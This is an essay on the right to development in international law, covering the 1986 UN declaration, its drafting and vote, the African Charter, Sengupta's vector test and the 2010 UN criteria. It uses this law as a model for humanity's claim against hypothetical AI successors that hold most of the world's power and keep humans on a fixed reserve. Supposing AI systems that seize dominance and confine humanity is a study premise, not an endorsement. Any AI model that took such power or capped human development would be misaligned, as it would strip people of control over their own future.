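# The right to development in international law as a model for humanity's claim against AI successors

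## What the right to development is and why it might apply to humanity

The right to development is a human right that entitles every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The UN General Assembly declared it on 4 December 1986, two decades after newly independent countries began to press for it as a claim on richer ones. Lawyers still disagree about how much of it is legally binding.

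The people who argued for the right to development had in mind poor countries in a world economy that others ran. A newer question is whether the right could serve as a model for humanity as a whole. Suppose that AI systems more capable than humans came to hold most of the world's power and resources. Suppose also that these AI successors left humanity alive and comfortable on a fixed reserve, meaning a guaranteed quantity of territory or resources that never grows. Would they owe humanity anything more? No such successors exist, and nobody knows whether any will.

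The reserve is a hard case because people there would not have to suffer. They could have food, medicine and safety, but they would lack room to grow. If the reserve starts as a tenth of all resources and the total then grows a hundredfold, humanity's portion falls to a thousandth, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Some writers on advanced AI have proposed giving humanity a fixed percentage of the total, which would prevent this decline but still cap humanity's share. An open-ended claim is a claim to keep developing in directions humanity chooses, with no limit that others set in advance.

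### Why this right and not another

A well-run reserve could honour most of the familiar human rights, including the rights to life, food, health and education. Self-determination is harder to satisfy. It is a people's right to decide its political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development, and it appears in identical words as Article 1 of both 1966 human rights Covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Whelan (2014) quotes the article in full in *Under the Aegis of Man*, a history of the right to development's beginnings. The article also forbids depriving a people of its own means of subsistence. A fixed reserve respects that prohibition, but the article leaves open whether a people can pursue its development freely enough inside a boundary that someone else drew.

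The right to development adds improvement, since the 1986 declaration requires development policy to aim at the "constant improvement" of everyone's well-being, with people taking an active part. Elsewhere these elements appear separately. In the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, for instance, Article 1 covers self-determination and Article 11 covers the continuous improvement of living conditions. Only the right to development combines rising welfare and the choice of direction in one entitlement, so a settlement that froze either would at least be open to challenge.

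The right to development is also unusual because weaker peoples have claimed it from stronger outsiders, whereas a typical human right protects people against their own government. Whelan describes its earliest form as a right held by underdeveloped states, with the duty falling on the developed world and the international organisations it effectively controlled. Humanity would be in roughly the same position relative to AI successors, but with a much wider gap in power. This is only an analogy, since no existing text puts a duty on an AI system.

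### Holders, duties and legal force

A right-holder is owed something under a right, and a duty-bearer owes it. Often both are easy to identify. For example, a prisoner holds the right not to be tortured, and the state that runs the prison bears the duty. They are harder to identify for the right to development. Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN's legal library, treats individuals as the holders and the state as the primary duty-bearer. But the declaration also covers peoples, and Subedi thinks it can therefore be read as making states holders too, with claims against other states and possibly against the international community. A state may then hold the right against other states while also owing it to its own people.

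Governments have exploited that double role. In *The Right to Development*, Ibhawoh (2011) writes that states have used the right as "both a sword and as a shield". He gives the example of China, whose officials have invoked it to demand better terms of trade and to deflect criticism of the country's human rights record. He also criticizes rich countries, many of which dwell on what poor governments owe their own citizens and resist any change to global trade and finance. Whoever bargained with AI successors on humanity's behalf could similarly claim the right in everybody's name and then deny it to the people they represented.

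An individual right belongs to one person, who can claim it alone, while a collective right belongs to a group or to its members jointly, and no single member can claim it. One Senegalese citizen, for example, cannot exercise Senegal's self-determination. Some lawyers doubt that a collective right can be a human right. D'Sa, in *The 'Right to Development' and the New International Economic Order*, defines human rights as the rights of individual human beings. According to Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, northern states wanted an individual right and southern states a collective one, and the 1986 declaration included both. Humanity's case relies more on the collective right, because each person on the reserve might live well and have no personal complaint even if the group had lost its say over how far it could develop.

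Collective rights of this sort belong to "peoples", a word no treaty defines. According to Mussi, the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, which advises the Human Rights Council, takes the view that no single definition could fit every situation. African human rights bodies have looked for shared traits such as language, culture, territory and history. Mussi summarizes a people as a group that shares traits of this kind and lives within the jurisdiction of a state. Humanity fits this description badly, because it has thousands of languages and no state has jurisdiction over all of it.

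Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a General Assembly declaration does not bind anyone by itself, though it can shape later treaties and the way governments argue. Subedi says that the 1986 declaration is not legally binding. Tadeg, writing in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, regards the existence of a legal right to development as unresolved, particularly where states claim it. Other critics, whom Ibhawoh cites, think the right is so broad that it means nothing and that no state could ever deliver all of it. Ibhawoh replies that they look only for courts and binding texts, and so miss how decades of argument have helped clarify concepts and shift opinion. His reply only partly helps humanity, because a model can do without a court but still needs definite content, and the critics' main objection is that the right lacks it.

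### From the UN Charter to the African Charter

The right to development has roots in the UN Charter of 1945. Article 55 requires the organisation to promote higher living standards and "conditions of economic and social progress and development", and Article 56 commits all members to "joint and separate action" to that end. The stated reason is that stability and well-being make for peaceful relations among nations, based on respect for the equal rights and self-determination of peoples. Members thus promised to cooperate, but the Charter did not yet give any country a right to development that it could claim against another.

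Decolonisation produced the states that claimed a right to development. In *A longer African history*, Plagis (2023) traces the demands behind it to the 1900 Pan-African Conference in London, where delegates called for education, self-development and self-government for Africans, though she does not claim that the conference led directly to the law. Most African colonies were independent by the late 1960s, but economic independence had not followed automatically, as Carty observes in *From the Right to Economic Self-Determination to the Right to Development*.

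One answer was permanent sovereignty over natural resources, a people's right to control and dispose of the natural wealth in its territory. Chile wanted control of its copper and pushed hard for the principle, while Western governments worried about nationalisation. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on it in December 1962, by 87 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. Whelan points out that the resolution imposed no specific obligations beyond respect for the right itself and created no machinery to monitor compliance. It was in effect a rule of non-interference, which AI successors could fully obey by leaving the reserve alone.

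Doudou Thiam, Senegal's foreign minister, wanted more than that. Whelan identifies his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 1966 as the first official statement of a "right to development" at the UN. Thiam said the ratio of incomes between developed and underdeveloped countries had risen from 15 to 1 in 1938 to 35 to 1 in 1966, and was on course to reach 40 to 1 by 2000. He blamed a division of labour in which poor countries sold raw materials and bought finished goods on worsening terms, not a lack of resources, since they held half the world's petroleum and 70 percent of its diamonds. His complaint was about a gap that kept widening under rules others had written, which is closer to the situation on a fixed reserve than poverty alone would be. The parallel is limited because Thiam also accused the rich countries of pillage, which a reserve need not involve.

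At a meeting of developing countries in Algiers the next year, delegates disagreed about why rich countries owed them anything. Madagascar's representative thought the developed countries should give back what they had taken by force. Ghana's representative dismissed that as a demand for "conscience money" and wanted reasonable requests that took account of the developed countries' real interests. Thiam wanted aid to become a legal obligation instead of charity. Humanity could not use all of these arguments, because restitution works only against a party that has taken something, so it would depend on how the successors had gained their position.

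The campaign peaked in 1974. On 1 May the General Assembly adopted its declaration on a New International Economic Order, a programme to change the rules of world trade and development in favour of poorer countries. In December it adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. By then the campaign used less moral language. Whelan finds no mention of human rights in the May declaration and only one specific mention in the December charter, included because the United States insisted on it.

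By that time Kéba M'Baye, a Senegalese judge, had recast the claim as a human right. Whelan, Kanade and Puvimanasinghe (2020) note in *History and Evolution of the RtD* that most histories begin with his 1972 lecture in Strasbourg. Thiam had used the phrase earlier, but Plath, in *Kéba M'Bayes Arbeitspapier über das Recht auf Entwicklung*, credits M'Baye with the first systematic conception of a human right to development. Plagis quotes a summary by the legal scholar U. O. Umozurike, in which M'Baye held that no right can be separated from existence, from a rising standard of living or, as a result, from development. A defender of the fixed reserve would reject the step from existence to a *rising* standard. In this summary, M'Baye asserts that link without proving it.

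M'Baye took development to include changes in a society's structures and ways of thinking as well as economic growth. He also saw that calling it a human right was awkward, because development concerns a region, a state or a set of states, while human rights usually concern a single person. He placed the duty on outsiders, and Ibhawoh reads him as saying that developing countries have a claim to a process of equitable development and that the international community is obliged to cooperate.

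In 1977, with M'Baye presiding, the UN Commission on Human Rights called for a study of the right to development. In 1979 it affirmed that this right is a human right. UNESCO's *Les dimensions internationales du droit au développement comme droit de l'homme* (1979), a contribution to that study, puts it among the "solidarity rights". In this scheme, civil and political rights keep the state from interfering, and economic and social rights oblige it to provide services or benefits. People can enjoy a solidarity right only if all the forces in society combine their efforts.

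The right first became binding in Africa, through *The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights*, which the Organisation of African Unity adopted in 1981. The first paragraph of Article 22 gives every people a right to economic, social and cultural development, with "due regard to their freedom and identity" and an equal share in the common heritage of mankind. (Common heritage is the legal term for things such as the deep seabed, which no state may take for itself.) The second paragraph gives states the duty, "individually or collectively, to ensure the exercise of the right". M'Baye's own first draft of the Charter had no such article. It appeared after a meeting of experts in Dakar in late 1979, and Plagis finds almost no record of who proposed it.

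The wording of Article 22 is narrower than the history might suggest. It gives the right to peoples and does not mention individuals, political development or constant improvement. Taken alone, it would therefore support humanity's claim to direct its own development better than its claim to rising welfare. It also applies only regionally. Mussi calls the African Charter the only treaty that recognises the right, although Subedi also lists Article 37 of the Arab Charter on Human Rights.

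### Five questions for every case

The claimants, duties and reasons changed repeatedly between 1945 and 1981, and continued to change afterwards. We can compare the later texts, rulings and proposals by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who holds the right? It may be a person, a people, a state or humanity as a whole. If only groups within states can hold it, humanity's claim fails at once.
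2. What does it contain? A fixed reserve can meet a guarantee of subsistence. A right to rising welfare, or to a say in decisions, asks for more.
3. Who owes it? The candidates so far are a people's own government, other states and the international community, and AI successors are none of these.
4. On what ground? The delegates at Algiers could not agree whether the rich owed restitution, owed a legal duty or simply had an interest in helping.
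5. What happens on breach? The 1962 resolution on natural resources had no procedure for violations at all. A court can order land returned or compensation paid, but only against a party that will obey it or that somebody else can compel.

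## The 1986 Declaration: its text, its vote and its ambiguities

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) has a preamble of 16 paragraphs and ten short articles. It is still the main global statement of the right, and a UN working group reused much of its wording in the draft treaty it completed in 2023. The declaration grants the right broadly but is much less definite about who must do what. Several of its key phrases have more than one reasonable reading, which matters for anyone using it as a model.

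### Five years of drafting

The UN Commission on Human Rights set up a working group of 15 government experts in 1981. The experts first agreed to write a declaration, but they worked slowly. According to the procedural history that accompanies Subedi's note, they had held nine sessions by December 1984 and were still discussing parts of the preamble and the first four articles.

Whether the right belongs to individuals or collectives was one of the hardest disputes between northern and southern states. As Mussi explains, the compromise was to give the right to "every human person and all peoples". But the text has no rule for cases in which the two claims conflict. If a government flooded a valley to supply the whole country with electricity, for example, both the country's people and the families in the valley could invoke the right. The preamble helps a little, because it rules out using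 some human rights to justify the denial of others, but it does not rank two holders of the same right.

In March 1985 France asked the Commission to postpone action because it thought the text needed more analysis. The meeting record of the United Nations (1985) lists Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that voted with France. The Commission still sent the unfinished papers to the General Assembly. That November Yugoslavia introduced a complete draft in the Third Committee, which handles human rights for the Assembly. The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Alternative Approaches and Ways and Means Within the United Nations System* (1985), reproduces the draft, which is close to the final text.

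Governments still disagreed about whether to limit peoples' sovereignty over their natural wealth. The Yugoslav draft gave peoples full sovereignty without any limit. The Netherlands co-sponsored an amendment to replace this with the wording of the 1966 Covenants, which let peoples dispose of their wealth freely but require them to respect obligations arising from international economic cooperation and international law. That condition could benefit a foreign company with a mining contract. The final Article 1(2) keeps the phrase "full sovereignty" but makes it subject to the Covenants, so the limit applies by cross-reference.

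Pakistan proposed an extra article listing aims for international cooperation, including more grants and cheap loans for developing countries, a solution to their debts and the removal of trade barriers. The committee put the matter off until 1986. The final declaration requires states to cooperate but lists none of these aims.

### What the right includes

Article 1(1) entitles people to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development. People in a well-supplied reserve could enjoy a good deal. But they would participate little if AI successors made all the important decisions, and they would have few ways to contribute if nothing they did affected anything outside the reserve. The article also requires that all human rights can be fully realized within development, so economic growth that a government achieves through forced labour would not qualify.

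The declaration describes the right as "inalienable", which normally means that its holder cannot give it away. If one generation accepted a permanent reserve in exchange for safety, its descendants could argue that it had no power to give up their right to develop. However, the declaration does not address such bargains and has no procedure for undoing one.

Under Article 1(2), the right also implies the full realization of self-determination, including a people's sovereignty over "all their natural wealth and resources". The word "their" restricts this protection to what a people already owns and gives it no claim to anybody else's wealth. If humanity's natural wealth means everything inside the reserve, the article prevents the successors from taking it back but does not oblige them to add to it. To claim resources outside the reserve, humanity would first have to show that they had been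 its own.

Article 2(1) makes the human person the "central subject of development", who should take an active part in it and benefit from it. The drafters were concerned that governments might pursue national growth at their people's expense. Under the same wording, enormous economic growth that benefited only AI systems would not count as development, whatever other value it might have.

Article 2(2) makes all human beings responsible for development, individually and collectively, and refers to their "duties to the community". Mussi questions whether individuals can bear such a duty, since the declaration does not develop the idea. The provision's clearest effect is to make people more than recipients of aid. A government could also cite it to demand sacrifices from its citizens, although the same paragraph requires full respect for their human rights.

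The declaration does not define "peoples", and it is almost as unclear about participation. Article 2(3) requires participation to be "active, free and meaningful", which Mussi notes could mean a share in the decision or mere consultation. She argues that participation is meaningful only if it could influence the outcome. The UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to development, an independent expert, made a similar point in 2025. AI successors might survey every human once a year and then carry on with their own plans. That would comply with the article if consultation is enough, but on Mussi's reading it would comply only if people's answers could change those plans. She does not go so far as to give participants a veto.

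### What "constant improvement" requires

The Declaration's most important phrase for a human claim is "constant improvement", in Article 2(3). That article gives states the right and the duty to make national development policies, which must aim to constantly improve the well-being of the whole population and of each person in it.

Article 2(3) governs the aim of a state's policies and does not guarantee a result. A government whose people become poorer in a drought has not broken it if its policies were meant to improve their lives. A government that planned to hold living standards where they were would break it, even if they rose. Aiming to raise the average is not enough either, because the aim must cover the whole population and every individual in it.

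A fixed reserve could therefore conflict with the article from its first day, before conditions got any worse, if its designers intended only to keep people at their present level. But the article is about well-being, which can rise on a fixed stock of resources. People on the reserve might invent better medicines, design better schools and live longer every decade on the same land. Article 2(3) thus counts against a freeze on welfare but not, by itself, against a freeze on territory or energy. Anyone claiming more resources would need a further argument, for example that improvement had stalled for lack of them.

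"Constant" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means that policy must aim for well-being to rise without pause. Read loosely, it means that improvement remains a goal however much people have already gained. The looser reading is more plausible, since every country has bad years, and it fits better with Article 10, which calls for steps towards the "progressive enhancement" of the right. Neither reading sets a level at which a state may stop trying, unlike a poverty line or a guaranteed minimum, which a reserve could be built to meet.

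Article 2(3) requires fair distribution of the benefits of development as well as participation in it. A defender of the reserve might argue that humans have no claim to the benefits of the successors' growth because they took no part in it. But it would be odd if a powerful party could shut people out and then cite their absence as a reason to give them nothing. This reply assumes that humans and AI successors belong to the same process of development, which the declaration does not establish, because Article 2(3) concerns a state's policies towards its own population.

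The words "right and duty" create a different difficulty. The duty to make policy protects the population, whereas the right to make it is one a government can assert against outsiders. Subedi's reading of states as right-holders rests partly on this phrase, which also lets a government present its own plan as its people's choice. The declaration requires popular participation, but not elections or any other test of whether the government speaks for the people.

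### What states owe

Article 3(1) gives states "the primary responsibility" for creating both national and international conditions favourable to the right. The preamble is narrower and gives people's own states the primary responsibility for creating such conditions. A poor country can therefore cite the article in a dispute with a rich one, which can cite the preamble in reply.

According to Subedi, a high-level UN task force later divided the responsibility into three levels: states acting together in global and regional partnerships, states acting alone when they make policy for their own populations, and states acting alone when their policies affect people outside their jurisdiction. AI successors would resemble a state at the third level, provided that humans governed the reserve themselves. They would resemble it only in the kind of effect they had, since the task force was writing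 about states.

Under Article 3(3), states have a duty to cooperate in ensuring development and removing obstacles to it. Article 4(1) adds a duty to take steps, individually and collectively, to formulate international development policies. The wording on what developing countries should receive is less direct. Article 4(2) states that "sustained action is required" and that effective cooperation "is essential", but does not identify who must act or how much they must do. Mussi thinks the controversy over these provisions is understandable, given the cost to developed countries and the absence of specific steps.

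The domestic duties are more concrete. Article 8 requires equality of opportunity in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing and employment, and in the fair distribution of income. It also calls for reforms to end social injustice and measures to ensure that women have an active role in development. An investigator could check much of this, for instance by comparing school places or clinic visits between two regions.

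Article 8 requires equality of opportunity "at the national level". Equality between nations appears only in the preamble, which describes equal opportunity for development as a prerogative of both nations and the individuals in them. A reserve for humans could fully satisfy Article 8 if everyone inside had the same chances, even if humanity as a whole had far fewer than its successors. An objection to that gap would have to rely on the preamble, which can guide the reading of the articles but does not impose a separate duty.

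Article 9 makes all aspects of the right "indivisible and interdependent". This helps humanity because it prevents a stronger party from offering excellent hospitals as a substitute for participation. But some scholars find the content of the right too abstract to translate easily into obligations, and Mussi suggests that Article 9 may make this worse. If all aspects of the right depend on each other, it can look more like a framework for interpreting other rights than an entitlement of its own.

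Indivisibility also provides no rule for resolving a conflict between two aspects of the right. Suppose a people freely chose a static way of life, as some religious communities do. Self-determination would support their choice, while Article 2(3) would still require policies that aim at improvement. We could reconcile the two by letting the people decide what well-being means, but the declaration does not define the word.

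Article 10 calls for policy, legislation and other measures to ensure the full exercise and gradual enhancement of the right. It sets no deadline and creates no complaints procedure or monitoring body. Subedi observes that the declaration left the United Nations and its members to work out how to realize the right.

### The vote of 4 December 1986

The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Provisional verbatim record of the 97th meeting* (1986) lists the United States as the only country that voted against. Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. Other rich countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, voted in favour, as did China and the Soviet Union.

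The United States did not explain its vote at this meeting. Its silence there is not evidence of its reasons, because the presiding officer had reminded delegations to explain each vote only once, either in the Third Committee or in the plenary. The United States had taken part in the drafting through its expert in the working group, Professor Peter L. Berger, who submitted papers in 1981 and 1982.

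On the same day, the United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on the indivisibility and interdependence of economic, social, cultural, civil and political rights, which passed by 129 votes to 1 with 25 abstentions. Article 6 of the declaration contains the same principle. This suggests that the United States objected to the declaration partly because it gave economic and political rights equal standing, though a vote without a stated reason cannot prove it. *Explanation of Vote* (2014), by the U.S. Delegation to the UN Human Rights Council, refers to "long-standing concerns about the notion of the right to development". It shows that the disagreement lasted, but it is weak evidence of what American officials thought 28 years earlier.

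Finland, speaking also for Denmark, Iceland and Sweden, was more forthcoming. It feared that a human right to development would weaken the protection of individuals against oppression by the state. The four governments found the idea of "human rights of peoples" vague and its connotations unacceptable. They also rejected any suggestion that individual rights must wait for a certain level of development or for a new economic order. They would have accepted the declaration as a whole after separate votes on two paragraphs of the preamble, on Article 1, which defines the right, and on Article 5.

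Norway made nearly the same criticisms but voted in favour. It welcomed the passages on the role of the individual and hoped the right would develop in a way that met its concerns. France also voted in favour, but it considered the phrase about the human rights "of peoples and human beings" redundant, since human rights already have an individual and a collective side. Colombia's representative was much more enthusiastic, seeing "universal recognition" of the right and praising Yugoslavia's patient negotiation. The 146 governments that voted in favour therefore did not all read the definition the same way, and at least one feared its effects.

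A separate resolution on the right to development, which Pakistan had proposed, received less support at the same meeting. The Assembly adopted it by 133 votes to 11, with 12 abstentions. Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal voted against it, although they had just voted for the declaration.

### Rio, Vienna and the rights of Indigenous peoples

Governments took up the right to development again in June 1992, at the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 3 of the Rio Declaration, fulfilling the right must meet the "developmental and environmental needs" of both living people and later generations fairly. The United States issued a separate statement opposing the idea of development as a right. Subedi nevertheless thinks that Principle 3's prescriptive wording and wide support strengthened the right's status.

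Principle 3 helps humanity because it covers people who do not yet exist. If the population of a fixed reserve doubles, each person's share of its resources halves, so an arrangement that is fair to the first inhabitants may be unfair to their grandchildren. But meeting "needs" is a more modest standard than constant improvement, and a large enough reserve with a stable population might meet everybody's needs indefinitely.

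A year later, on 25 June 1993, the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna adopted its own declaration by consensus. In the passage Marks (2020) quotes, the declaration calls the right "universal and inalienable" and treats it as integral to fundamental human rights. The United States, which had cast the one recorded vote against the principle, this time accepted the right's inclusion. Mussi connects this change to the easier international climate after the Cold War. But consensus means only that no state insisted on a vote, and a government can join it while keeping its own view of what the words require.

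The UN summits in Copenhagen and Beijing endorsed the right again in 1995, as did the Millennium Declaration of 2000, in which governments promised to make it "a reality for everyone". Most of these texts add little to its content.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007 by 143 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, is an exception. Article 23, which Subedi lists among the later expressions of the right to development, gives Indigenous peoples the right to set their own priorities and strategies for exercising that right. It applies to groups that live inside states and may disagree with the governments that claim to speak for them. The 1986 text leaves policy-making to states and does not protect such groups as clearly. Article 23 is also a better guide to humanity's position than a right held by a sovereign state, because humans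 on a reserve would live in a world that somebody else dominated.

### Why repetition has not made it binding

The 146 votes for the Declaration in 1986 gave it a great deal of political support, and each later declaration added more, but a large majority does not turn a General Assembly declaration into law.

Such a text can lead to binding law in two main ways. States can put its content into a treaty and ratify it, as African states had already done for their own region. The content can also become customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. Repeated declarations can be evidence of that belief, but here the evidence is mixed, because Norway and France attached reservations to their support and the United States rejected the idea of the right at Rio before accepting it at Vienna. Lawyers would also need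 to find the practice itself, such as rich countries regularly changing their trade or aid policies because they thought they legally had to.

Custom also needs a reasonably definite rule, because it would be hard to show that states accept a duty as law if they have never agreed what the duty is. Subedi acknowledges that the declaration does not clearly specify the obligations that flow from the right, and he thinks they still need to be made concrete.

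Some lawyers still give the declaration considerable legal weight. Subedi thinks the right has met the procedural requirements for a new internationally recognized human right. He also suggests that Articles 1 and 6 together can be read as legally requiring human rights norms to regulate the process of development. On this view, a development agency could not treat human rights as optional when planning a dam or a resettlement scheme. Mussi calls the declaration "soft law", meaning a text that influences legal argument without creating enforceable duties. She adds that most scholars now accept development as a distinct human right, though its content and the duties of states remain unclear.

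The UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development rejects the charge that the right is vague and infers its main characteristics from the wording of Article 1. Its chair, Mihir Kanade, told the Human Rights Council in 2022 that the vagueness was a myth. He has a reasonable case for the right's general structure, since Article 1 identifies who holds the right and three things they are entitled to. His case is weaker for Article 4, which does not say how large the duty is or how states should divide it.

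A United Nations press release (1997) mentions the inclusion of the declaration in the International Bill of Human Rights among the matters before the Third Committee. That name usually covers the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two Covenants of 1966. Inclusion would have raised the 1986 declaration's prestige without making it a treaty. The Universal Declaration is itself a General Assembly resolution, and states needed the Covenants to turn most of its content into treaty obligations.

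## When is the right fulfilled? Sengupta's definition and the UN indicators

The 1986 declaration requires states to aim at constant improvement, but it has no test for whether a people's situation has improved. Arjun Sengupta, an Indian economist, tried to supply one. In 1998 the UN set up a working group of governments on the right to development and an independent expert to report to it, a post Sengupta took. Delegates had trouble with parts of his first two reports, so his *Third report of the independent expert on the right to development* (Sengupta, 2001) explains the theory again and answers their questions.

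### A right to a process

Sengupta thinks that some kinds of development cannot be the object of a human right. Output might rise sharply while only the rich gain, or exporters might prosper while the rest of the economy stays the same. Economists would ordinarily call either one development, but for Sengupta neither can be a human right if inequality grows, if health and education do not improve, or if the government violates civil and political rights. He relies on Article 1 of the declaration, which refers to a development in which people can fully realize all their rights, and infers that the right is to that particular process.

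A government could meet the rights to food, education and housing one at a time, openly and fairly, and still not deliver the right to development. It might pay for school meals with loans that forced it to close clinics ten years later. Sengupta wants the programmes for these rights to fit together and to last. He describes the aim as expanding people's freedom "to improve their well-being and to realize what they value", which leaves them some choice of direction.

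Sengupta's later paper, *The human right to development* (2004), treats both the process of development and its outcomes as human rights. African human rights law turned this pairing into a two-part test. Sengupta describes the right as "exercised collectively but enjoyed individually". A people claims a development policy together, but the benefits have to reach each of its members. This partly answers the objection that only individuals can hold human rights.

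### The vector of rights

Sengupta writes the right as a vector, meaning a list of numbers that one keeps separate and does not add up. In symbols:

R = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, g)

Each r stands for how far people enjoy one human right, such as food, health, education, housing or free speech. The g stands for growth in the resources that make further progress possible, including national output, technology and institutions. The 2001 report includes growth in the vector, while Sengupta's 2002 article in *Human Rights Quarterly* makes this optional.

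The right to development improves when at least one component rises and none falls. Suppose a country scores 60 for food, 50 for health and 70 for free speech, each out of 100, and its growth does not change. A move from (60, 50, 70) to (65, 50, 70) is an improvement. A move to (80, 60, 65) is not an improvement, because free speech has fallen, even though the total has risen from 180 to 205. Sengupta reasons that no human right ranks above another, so a government cannot make up for a loss in one with a gain in another.

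The move to (80, 60, 65) is not a decline either, since going back would lower food and health. The test does not rank the two situations. It has the same structure as what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but Sengupta applies it to rights instead of people.

This rule would help the weaker party in a settlement. AI successors that took away humanity's say in its own affairs could not call the result development, even if they provided much better medicine in return. Sengupta also requires governments to pursue every component in a participatory, transparent and accountable way, without discrimination, so even a benevolent administrator who raised every score would not fulfil the right without consulting people.

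But the rule is very strict. A quarantine that saved thousands of lives would also restrict free movement, so a year with a quarantine might not count as an improvement. The result also depends on how finely one divides the list. If free speech falls from 70 to 65 while voting rights rise from 50 to 60, a single score that averages the two rises from 60 to 62.5 and hides the loss. But with hundreds of narrow components, something nearly always gets worse.

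Growth fits the rule awkwardly because Sengupta puts growth *rates* into the vector. If the rule is taken literally, an economy that slowed from 4 percent growth to 3 percent would fail the test even though it had grown. An economy with growth constant at zero would pass if some right improved. He cannot have intended this, because he thinks the resource base must expand.

Sengupta argues that growth is needed for practical reasons. A government can sometimes move money from schools to clinics without harming the schools, but it can't do this indefinitely. It will eventually need more money to keep improving and to cover all rights. He also thinks growth counts as part of the right only if it reduces disparities, and that growth may need substantial international cooperation.

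Someone living on a fixed reserve could use this argument to claim more than rising comfort, because it makes growing resources part of the right itself. It does not support a claim to more territory, since output, technology and institutions can all grow on the same land, at least for a time. Sengupta does not discuss what happens when a physical limit stops that growth.

### Constant improvement below a ceiling

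Sengupta's test measures only the direction of change between two moments. It sets no level that people must reach, so a country that goes from 5 to 6 on every score has improved, while one that stays at 95 has not. It also sets no minimum rate of improvement, so a gain of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a gain of ten.

The test also sets no end point, and a people could keep improving forever without getting very far. Suppose its well-being rises by 1 point in the first year, 1/2 in the next, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After n years the total gain is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is always less than 2. If the people started at 60, it would never reach 62, even though its well-being rose every year.

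Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If the yearly gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also fall towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number. It does so slowly, and takes more than 12,000 years to pass 10. The two patterns look alike at the start:

| Year | Total gain if each gain is half the last | Total gain if the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
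| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |

Human well-being can therefore keep improving and still never pass a ceiling that somebody else has chosen. The designers of a reserve could cap it at 62, let it rise slowly towards that figure, and truthfully report an improvement every year. A fixed supply of energy might have the same effect without anyone intending it, if each new energy saving were smaller than the last.

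Neither the declaration nor Sengupta's test sets a minimum size for an improvement. One could reasonably object that nobody would notice a gain of 1/512 of a point, which is what the halving pattern yields in the tenth year, and that a sensible court would refuse to call it an improvement. If every year had to bring some minimum gain, however small, there could be no ceiling. Even at 0.01 a year, the total would reach 2 points in 200 years and keep rising. To rule out a ceiling, one would have to add such a minimum or find another ground, such as a people's right to decide for itself how far it develops.

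### The task force's criteria of 2010

The UN's other attempt at a test relied on statistics. At its first session in 2004, a high-level task force of experts advising the working group called for practical tools for policymakers. It adopted 13 preliminary criteria in 2005 and spent the next three years trying them out on global development partnerships. It then rebuilt the list with help from two consultants, one in human rights law and one in development economics. The result is the UN Human Rights Council's *Right to development criteria and operational sub-criteria* (2010).

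The document begins with a "core norm", a one-sentence statement that peoples and individuals have a right to the constant improvement of their well-being and to a national and global environment that favours just and participatory development. Under the 1986 declaration, a state's policies must aim at constant improvement. The task force made the considerably stronger claim that people are entitled to it. However, the task force was a committee of experts and could not change the declaration.

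The right has three attributes below the core norm. The task force divided these into 18 criteria and 68 sub-criteria, to which it attached 149 numbered indicators.

| Attribute | Criteria | Sub-criteria | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive and human-centred development policy | 10 | 39 | Life expectancy, child mortality, external debt relative to exports, electricity consumption |
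| Participatory human rights processes | 5 | 17 | Freedom of speech, published procedures for public participation, control of corruption |
| Social justice in development | 3 | 12 | Income inequality, global gaps in income, secure land rights |

The task force meant the criteria to last and thought they might one day go into guidelines or a binding treaty. It expected the indicators to change with circumstances and the available data. It chose them from thousands of possibilities, preferring figures that were reliable and comparable between countries, and sometimes settled for a substitute. For example, the table lists child stunting (low height for age), but the note defining the indicator uses the share of children who are underweight.

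A few indicators have targets, such as 0.7 percent of national income for rich countries' aid and inflation below 20 percent for stable prices. Most have no target, so they can show whether something has risen or fallen but not whether it is high enough.

The task force also used two kinds of poverty line. For poor countries the line is $1.25 a day, and for high-income countries it is half the median income, so it rises as the country gets richer. A reserve could keep everyone above a fixed line for ever, but if the line were half the median income of a world that included the successors, the same people could become poorer relative to it every year without losing anything. The task force applied the moving line only within countries, but it included global income gaps as a separate indicator.

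Another indicator compares a country's share of votes at the International Monetary Fund with its share of world trade. A weaker party needs this sort of measure because it concerns influence over an institution that others dominate. But trade is a poor basis for comparison for humanity, because if humans carried on a thousandth of all trade, a thousandth of the votes would seem fair.

Many of the indicators are percentages, so once every child completes primary school and every household has clean water, these figures cannot rise, whatever people go on to achieve. The task force chose them to track poverty and unequal access, and they work well for that. They would be much less useful for checking whether people who were already comfortable could still develop further.

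There is also no rule for combining the 149 indicators into a verdict. Sengupta's rule, a natural candidate, would let a government claim an improvement only in a period when no indicator got worse. In practice somebody would have to decide which declines mattered, which is the kind of trade-off he wanted to exclude.

### How governments received the criteria

When governments discussed a preliminary version in 2009, they were fairly positive about the general approach and generally supported the three attributes, especially social justice and equity, according to the UN Human Rights Council document. But they disagreed on the details. Some found certain criteria too ambitious and doubted that anyone could design sub-criteria for them. Some asked for a shorter list without duplication, while others wanted more criteria under one of the headings.

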